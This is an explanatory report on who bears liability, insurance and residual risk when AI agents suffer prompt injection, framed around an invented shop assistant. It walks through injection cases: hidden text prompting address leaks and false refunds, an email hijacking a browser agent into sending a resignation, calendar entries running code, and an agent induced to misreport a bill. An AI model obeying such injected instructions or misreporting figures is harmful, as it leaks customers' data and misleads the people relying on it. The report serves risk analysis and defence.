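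Google uses stronger language in its terms for Antigravity, its tool for building software with agents. According to a copy of the terms in a software repository, the user is "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, its access to data and systems, and supervising it. In November 2025 Willison noted that Google's bug-reporting page listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity's browser agent as "known issues". Google was working on them but would not pay researchers for reporting them. A buyer who has accepted responsibility for the agent, and could have read about the flaws, will find it hard to argue that Google concealed them.

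These duties suit a firm that controls its agent's permissions, but they suit an ordinary user less well. Reviewing actions helps little when the user cannot see the dangerous instruction and the approval screen is vague.

Many agent features start as previews, so the terms for unfinished products deserve particular care. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* warn that beta services may not be suitable for production. Google Cloud advises against processing personal data with pre-release products unless it says otherwise, and its usual data protection terms don't apply to them. The mail assistant handles names and addresses, so the shop shouldn't build it on such a product. Google Cloud also has separate contract terms for AI agents, and its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* apply them to its research assistant, Co-Scientist. A buyer needs to read those as well as the general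 agreement.

Other businesses can bear risk too. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to merchants that supply it with product feeds, cap OpenAI's liability at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI.

A small shop has little chance of changing a large developer's terms, but it may be able to negotiate with the vendor that builds its assistant. A promise that no injection will ever succeed would be worth little, because the vendor can't keep it. The shop should ask for promises it can test:

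- The mail server sends replies only to the address on record.
- The vendor reports a known flaw within 24 hours.
- The shop can obtain complete logs after an incident.
- A higher cap applies to leaks of personal data.

If the first promise is false, the shop can prove a breach of contract without having to explain why the model followed the attacker's instructions.

### Who is liable when an agent acts wrongly

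Contracts divide losses only between the parties that signed them. The law determines what the shop owes an injured customer, and it doesn't treat an AI agent as a person who could be sued instead.

The best-known early decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt needed a flight after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the same website said they could not, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

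That was a small claim about wrong information, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But its reasoning applies easily to an agent. If the mail assistant tells an honest customer that she can return a lamp after 60 days, the shop will probably have to honour that promise or compensate her. An attacker who used hidden text to get the same promise would have a much weaker claim.

Newer American cases concern the companies that supply the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accuses Workday of discriminating through the screening software it provides to employers. The court allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' legal agent, and in May 2025 it let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants. It had not found that Workday discriminated against anyone. The case matters to vendors of AI agents because a supplier that takes over a decision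 may face claims directly from the people affected.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, filed in November 2025, Amazon objected to a browser agent that shops through customers' accounts. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026 because Perplexity seemed to have the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon suspended the order. The gym case also raises the question of whether the user's permission is enough, since the user could not authorise his agent to cancel another member's place.

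Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they were careless or that their system caused the loss. No court appears to have decided who pays when an injected instruction causes an agent to harm its owner.

In the EU, the customer whose address leaked could claim compensation from the shop under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that an organisation can be liable even when an outsider obtained the data, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. If the shop and a company processing data on its behalf are both responsible, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the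 other's share.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also lets victims claim from the manufacturer. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Weak cyber security can count as a defect. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

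The new directive would rarely help with the mail assistant's usual failures. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data files, but not for a privacy breach alone or a purely financial loss such as a false refund. If the violent former partner used the leaked address to find and injure the customer, though, she might have a claim against the assistant's manufacturer. Under the directive, a company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a shop that built its own assistant could be the defendant.

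The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Those claims therefore still depend on each country's own law.

### How three kinds of insurance would respond

A firm can insure against some of what its contracts leave it to pay. Policy wordings vary, so the following is only what each kind typically covers:

| Policy | Leaked address | False refund |
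|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Usually the best fit: pays for investigators, lawyers, notices to customers and their claims | Only with added fraud cover, often at a low limit |
| Professional liability | Pays if a client claims that negligent services caused a loss, but may leave data breaches to cyber insurance | Doesn't pay, because the shop lost its own money and nobody is claiming against it |
| Dedicated AI | Pays if the policy lists data leaks among the failures it covers | Pays if the policy covers an agent's wrongful transactions |

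Even the cyber policy could lead to a dispute. Many such policies cover only losses from unauthorised access or a security failure. In a prompt injection, the assistant opens the record with valid credentials that the shop gave it, so an insurer might argue that nobody broke in. The shop would reply that the attacker had no right to the data, whichever program fetched it. Some insurers have clarified their wording. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition introduced wording that explicitly includes security failures caused by AI.

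Fraud cover has a similar gap. It often pays when a criminal deceives an employee into sending money, but the mail assistant isn't an employee. The shop should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy also covers payments made by software that someone has manipulated.

Professional liability insurance is more useful to the vendor that built the assistant. If the assistant leaks customer data because it lacks a check on recipients, and the shop sues, the vendor's policy may pay for its defence and any damages. The shop benefits indirectly, because an insured vendor is more likely to be able to pay.

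### AI exclusions and dedicated policies

Some insurers are excluding losses caused by AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for several kinds of liability insurance, including professional liability. It applies to almost any use of AI.

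An exclusion like Berkley's could defeat a claim in which AI played only a small part. If the assistant drafts a reply and a clerk changes the address by mistake, an insurer could still argue that the loss arose from the use of AI. Verisk's exclusions matter less for the leaked address, since general liability policies often already exclude data breaches.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI system doesn't perform as intended. These policies have to define failure. An error rate above 5% is easy to check, but it is a poor test for attacks, because one successful attack email among 24,000 barely changes the error rate.

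The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to certification. In 2025 it published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. To be certified, a company must have its safeguards audited and let testers attack its agent. Organisations can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, but it covers how an organisation manages AI rather than how well a particular agent withstands attacks.

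Testing a specific agent is more informative, and a business that insures the agent has a reason to test it properly, though it also has a reason to sell certificates. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a good score on known attacks would reveal little about how the agent would handle new ones. The certificate also becomes less relevant once the shop changes the model or adds a tool.

### What a 10,000-euro deductible leaves to the shop

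A deductible is the part of each loss that the insured firm pays itself. If the shop has a deductible of 10,000 euros, it pays half the cost of each 20,000-euro leak, on top of the premium and any losses the policy excludes. It also pays the full 500 euros for each false refund, because that amount is below the deductible.

At 0.6 leaks a year, the insurer can expect to pay the shop 6,000 euros a year. The premium also has to cover the insurer's own costs and a reserve for bad years. If the insurer pays out 60 euros for every 100 it collects, the premium will be 10,000 euros. With insurance, leaks cost the shop an average of 16,000 euros a year, including the premium and its 6,000-euro share of the losses, compared with 12,000 euros without it.

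On average, insurance costs more than it pays out, but it reduces the loss in a bad year. Three leaks would cost the shop 60,000 euros without insurance and 40,000 with it, including the premium. On the invented figures, the chance of three or more leaks in a year is about 2%. A shop that could survive losing 60,000 euros might reasonably decline this policy.

Exclusions increase the shop's share of the loss. If the insurer refuses to pay for three leaks in ten, the shop bears an average of 13,000 euros per leak, or 65%.

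The definition of an event can matter even more. Suppose one injected text causes ten leaks in a morning, with total losses of 200,000 euros. If the policy treats the ten leaks as one event, the shop pays one deductible of 10,000 euros and the insurer owes the other 190,000, up to the policy's limit. If each leak is a separate event, the shop pays ten deductibles, or 100,000 euros. Since successful injections tend to come in clusters, the shop should settle the definition before it signs the policy.

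Insurance makes more sense after the shop adopts the recipient limit. If there is a 10% chance that data can still get out another way, the insurer's expected payment falls to 600 euros a year, and the premium could fall to 1,000 euros. That modest premium would cover the shop against a mistake in its own design.

### Why insurers find agents hard to price

Insurance can make a firm less careful, which economists call moral hazard. The recipient limit costs the shop about 600 euros a year in clerks' time and prevents 12,000 euros of leaks. If an insurer paid for every leak in full, the limit would save the shop nothing until the premium went up. With the 10,000-euro deductible, the limit still saves the shop 6,000 euros, so the shop has a good reason to keep it.

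Insurers also ask about a firm's controls and may refuse to pay if the answers are false. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password. If the shop tells its insurer that a clerk approves all refunds above 20 euros, a clerk has to keep approving them.

The second difficulty is a shortage of data. Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and agents have not been in use long enough to produce many. Published attack success rates are a poor substitute because they vary widely with the agent's environment and the attacker's effort. The insurer's expected payment is 6,000 euros a year if 5% of attacks on the mail assistant succeed, but 240 euros if 0.2% do. An insurer that can't tell which figure is closer has to charge for the uncertainty, limit its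 payments or exclude the risk.

Correlated losses are the most serious problem, because insurance works best when customers don't all suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of making a 100,000-euro claim. The insurer expects to pay a million euros a year. If the claims are independent, it will receive more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so two million euros would nearly always be enough.

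Now suppose all 1,000 shops use the same model and, once in 100 years, a new injection works on every assistant. The insurer pays 100 million euros in that year and nothing in the other 99. The average is still a million euros a year, but two million euros would cover only 2% of the claims in the bad year. Adding more shops with the same model would increase those claims.

Faulty software has already caused failures on this scale. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An injection would probably affect shops less evenly, because they give their assistants different tools and limits. An insurer can reduce the correlation between claims by covering firms that use different models, or by requiring limits that hold whatever the model does. It can also cap its total payments for a single flaw, but then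 the shop's claim may go partly unpaid if hundreds of other firms are attacked on the same day.

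## Accepting the risk that remains

Even with permission limits, a reviewer, monitoring and insurance, the shop will lose some money to false refunds. It accepts that loss when someone with the authority to stop the assistant compares the estimated loss with limits the shop set beforehand and decides to keep the assistant running. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the shop first has to avoid, reduce or share more of the risk.

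An assistant can also keep running without anyone having accepted the risk. This may be ignorance, if nobody at the shop has thought about hidden text in emails, or neglect, if a programmer reported the problem in March and nobody has decided what to do. A clerk who clicks "always allow" to stop the approval requests hasn't accepted the risk for the firm either. She hasn't seen an estimate of the risk, and she has no authority over the firm's money or its customers' data.

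The shop has to set its limits before it makes the estimate. If it sets them after it has built the assistant and seen 40,000 euros in saved wages, it will probably choose limits that the assistant meets.

### Limits on average loss, worst case and irreversible harm

Suppose the shop will accept an expected loss of up to 2,000 euros a year and a loss of up to 50,000 euros from any one incident, which is about what it could pay without closing. It also rules out any assistant that can reveal a customer's address to a stranger. With invented figures, three versions of the assistant compare like this:

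| Version | Expected loss a year | Largest loss from one incident | Can it reveal an address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays refunds of up to 50 euros | 30 × 50 = 1,500 euros | 3,000 euros | No |
| Can copy the whole customer list | 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 euros | 1,000,000 euros | Yes |
| Can reveal one address before an alarm stops it | 0.06 × 20,000 = 1,200 euros | 20,000 euros | Yes |

The version that can copy the customer list has the lowest expected loss, but a single incident would bankrupt the shop. Its expected loss also depends on the yearly chance of losing the list, which is the least reliable number in the table. If that chance is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss rises to 10,000 euros, while the worst case stays the same.

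Some firms define the worst case as the loss they would exceed in only one year in 100. By that measure, the copied list would count as no loss, because it happens less than once in 100 years. For agents, it's safer to use the largest loss the software permits as the worst case.

The version that reveals a single address meets both money limits. But the 20,000 euros cover only the shop's own costs, not the danger to the customer, so the shop needs a separate ban. It should ban the assistant from being able to read addresses, because it can check that ability but can't prove that no address will ever leak. An assistant that sees only delivery dates would comply.

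Dayos, a Singapore software company, sorts the work of its own IT support agent in a similar way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a repair that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

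Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which seems doubtful because a second reset can't take back what an attacker copied in the meantime.

Setting limits for acceptable risk can also lead a firm to overlook a severe one. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) has firms score impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and set a minimum for each. Only risks that reach both minimums need explicit controls. For an invented research agent, minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood reduced the list from 38 risks to 10. Prompt injection through malicious websites stayed on it with scores of 4 and 5. A copied customer database might score 5 for impact but only 2 for likelihood, so it would drop off, and the firm would accept the risk without anyone deciding to. Firms could prevent this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5 on the list.

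### What the record should contain

An entry such as "prompt injection: medium" is too vague to accept, because it doesn't say what could happen or to whom. For false refunds, the shop could write:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A customer falsely reports damage, openly or in hidden text, and the assistant refunds up to 50 euros |
| Estimate | 30 false refunds a year, or 1,500 euros |
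| Uncertainty | Between 10 and 60 a year, based on a three-month trial |
| Controls | 50-euro cap, one refund per order, 20 refunds a day |
| Owner | The head of customer service, who can switch off the refund tool |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new model or tool, a higher cap, a failed control, or more than ten false refunds in a quarter |

At the upper end of the range, the shop would lose 3,000 euros a year, more than its limit of 2,000. The owner can still reasonably accept the risk, because each loss is small and the shop can stop after a bad quarter. Ten false refunds a quarter would reach the yearly limit. Because a false claim looks like a genuine one, the shop can recognize a bad quarter only if someone investigates a sample of refunds. If the harm could be severe or irreversible, the owner should base the decision on the upper end of the range.

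The risk's owner needs the authority to accept it for the firm. A programmer can estimate the risk but usually lacks that authority. IMDA assigns decisions about what agents may do, and which data they may use, to leaders such as board members and department heads.

Some events should reopen the decision to accept the risk, because the assistant can change long before the review date. LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a software company's summary of the Singapore framework, lists model updates, changed tools, new areas of use, worse performance and new regulations. The shop should add any successful attack on another firm that uses the same model.

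The summary also tells firms to "formally accept" the residual risk. IMDA's own passage is less strict. It has organisations determine whether the remaining risk is tolerable and can be accepted, but doesn't prescribe a form or a signature. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has a similar step in its guidance on securing agents. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, organisations should repeat this step throughout a system's life.

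### RATION and risk limits for each tool call

An acceptance record covers the whole assistant for months at a time, whereas RATION, an October 2026 system by Du and colleagues, tries to apply a risk limit to every tool call. The idea comes from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Software measures the risk of each action, adds it to a running total and compares the total with a limit. Ordinary permissions check one call at a time, so they might let an injected instruction restart a service repeatedly until nobody can use it.

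RATION doesn't give each action a single risk score. It keeps several separate counts:

1. A language model sorts earlier requests into types of task. For each type, the system records which tools the agent used, how many calls it made, how many of those changed data or contacted outsiders, and how many tokens it needed. By default, the limit for each count is the level that 95% of the earlier runs stayed within.
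2. When a new request arrives, a language model picks the matching type and extracts any limits the user stated, such as one permitted recipient or at most three emails.
3. Ordinary software checks every call. It blocks a call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list for that type of task. If a call would exceed one of the counts, the software holds it, tells the agent to reread the request and raises that limit by half.

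Suppose 95% of the shop's refund cases needed at most two calls that change data or contact outsiders, one for the refund and one for the reply. RATION would hold a third such call and raise the limit to three, so the call would go through if the agent proposed it again. After five holds, the limit would be 2 × 1.5^5, or about 15. A stated total, such as three emails, would cap the damage, while RATION's rising limit only makes the agent reconsider.

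Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. On DTap, which covers 14 areas of work, RATION cut attack success from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed 69.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 65.7% without a defence. A defence that filters tools more strictly cut attack success to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of the tasks. On another benchmark, ASB, RATION reduced attack success from 46.8% to zero.

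They also switched on the limits one group at a time and measured how many attacks succeeded:

| Limits in use | DTap, telecoms tasks | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Stated limits on single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| The same, plus stated totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| The same, plus the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus counts from earlier runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

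Most of the improvement came from limits that users had stated. Limits based on counts from earlier runs helped on AgentDyn but stopped no additional attacks in the telecoms tasks. Attack success differed by less than one percentage point between limits set at the 80th percentile and limits set at the highest value seen. In these tests, at least, the choice between them wasn't a useful way to decide how much risk to accept.

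A firm needs to limit harm, but the counts measure only what is usual. Leaking an address takes one lookup and one reply, the same as a legitimate answer. In one successful attack on RATION, text added to a tool's description made the agent report a bill of $75.89 as $80. RATION couldn't catch this because it checks tool calls, not the agent's answers.

Du and colleagues suggest adding measures for particular uses. The shop could count the euros refunded each day and the number of different customers whose records the assistant opens, and set a limit on each based on its own criteria. It would also have to put limits on recipients in the standing instructions, because it can't trust limits that arrive in customers' emails.

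### Accepting a risk for other people

The shop can accept the loss of its own money, but it's less clear that it can accept the risk of a leaked address, which falls on customers who get little of the money the shop saves.

The shop could ask customers to agree to the risk in its terms of sale, but few would read the clause, and those who did couldn't estimate the risk. Some of the people affected aren't customers. If a woman has a lamp delivered to her sister, the shop holds the sister's address although the sister has never dealt with the shop.

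Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, though. The shop's delivery vans put pedestrians at risk without their consent. Most people tolerate the vans because drivers have to take reasonable care, nearly everyone benefits from deliveries, and injured people can claim compensation. By the same reasoning, the shop may expose customers to a small risk once it has taken the easy precautions, but it can't reasonably accept leaks that the recipient limit would prevent.

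Even if the assistant would leak fewer addresses than the clerks do, some customers may be worse off, such as a woman in hiding whose file the clerks know to handle carefully. The shop could let customers exclude their records from the assistant, but this helps only those who know about the option, so everyone else still needs the general limits.

A person whose bonus depends on the savings shouldn't be the one who accepts a risk for customers. In the gym case, Andrew wanted the place in the class, so he was poorly suited to accept a risk on behalf of the person who had that place.

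### What EU law lets a firm accept

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk to people, taking into account the state of the art and the cost of the measures. A firm may therefore leave some risk in place, but it can't omit a cheap and effective control just because paying for the leaks would cost less. A clause in the shop's terms wouldn't remove this duty.

Under the GDPR, a firm can't accept a high remaining risk to people on its own authority. If processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before the processing starts. If the firm can't bring the risk down, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator, which has up to eight weeks to give its advice and can take six more in complex cases. The regulator can also prohibit the processing.

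Barberá intends her method to complement this assessment, not replace it. If the shop rates a leaked address Very high on her matrix because nobody can undo the leak, a better filter can't lower that rating. The shop would have to consult the regulator or keep addresses away from the assistant.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act will apply only to providers of high-risk systems, so it wouldn't normally cover the mail assistant. These providers must reduce the remaining risk until they judge it acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. They have to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those they can't eliminate, and give the system's users the information they need. The Act sets no figure for "acceptable". Judging the whole system matters because ten risks that each cost 2,000 euros a year cost 20,000 together.

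Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Permission limits reduce the harm from prompt injection even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, so a provider would have a weak case for excluding it on the grounds that nobody can fix the model.

### Developers that release agents despite the risk

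OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the browser's safeguards included systems to detect and block attacks quickly, and a "Watch Mode" to keep users in control on sensitive sites. Users were already publishing successful attacks, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons.

In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a language model to search for attacks. In one attack it found, an email took control of the agent when a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

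OpenAI gives several reasons for continuing. The broad access that makes the agent dangerous also makes it useful. OpenAI also hopes to find attacks before outsiders do, because it can see the agent's reasoning and use a lot of computing power. It can't rule out attacks, so it aims to make them harder and more expensive. It advises users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests and give narrow instructions.

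Anthropic made a similar decision in November 2025, when it opened its Claude for Chrome extension to all Max plan subscribers. With new safeguards, 1.4% of an adaptive attacker's attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, down from 7.6% with the old safeguards. The company said even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk". Opus 5 has since resisted every attack in Anthropic's browser test, but Anthropic still warns on its help page that using the extension "carries inherent risks" and names prompt injection as the biggest.

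Critics doubt that the benefits justify the risk. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Brave, which makes a competing browser, considers all AI browsers vulnerable to attacks such as indirect prompt injection. The same month, Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz told TechCrunch that agentic browsers didn't yet offer enough value to justify their risk for most everyday uses. OpenAI's comparison with scams also leaves out a difference in scale, since an injection that works on one user's agent may work on thousands of others.

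Both companies name the risk and describe their controls, but neither post gives a limit the product had to meet before release or says what would make the company withdraw it. Much of the possible loss also falls on users and anyone whose private messages are in a user's inbox.

### Injections that vendors don't treat as flaws

Google lists data theft through Antigravity as a known issue and does not pay researchers for reporting it. There are several similar cases. In 2025, the security company FireTail showed that invisible characters in an email or calendar invitation could carry instructions to Gemini. Google classed this as social engineering, the manipulation of people, rather than as a security bug. That classification is hard to accept when the person can't see the text.

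In February 2026 the security company LayerX reported that a calendar entry could make Claude's desktop extensions run an attacker's code. Anthropic replied that the attack was outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is meant to withstand, because users choose the extensions and grant their permissions. LayerX objected that Claude could pass text from a harmless source to a tool with full access to the computer. A user who approved each extension separately may not have foreseen that combination.

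Vendors have a reasonable case for accepting the risk when the only complaint is that a model followed hidden text. Nobody can patch that tendency completely, and researchers could report new wordings forever. The case is much weaker when ordinary software lets the injection cause harm. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak, for example, because it controlled the software that let the data out.

If a vendor doesn't treat a reported problem as a flaw, its customers may get no fix, no date for one and no CVE number to search for. Each customer should then enter the problem in its own risk register and decide whether to keep using the product, because the vendor has accepted the risk only for itself.
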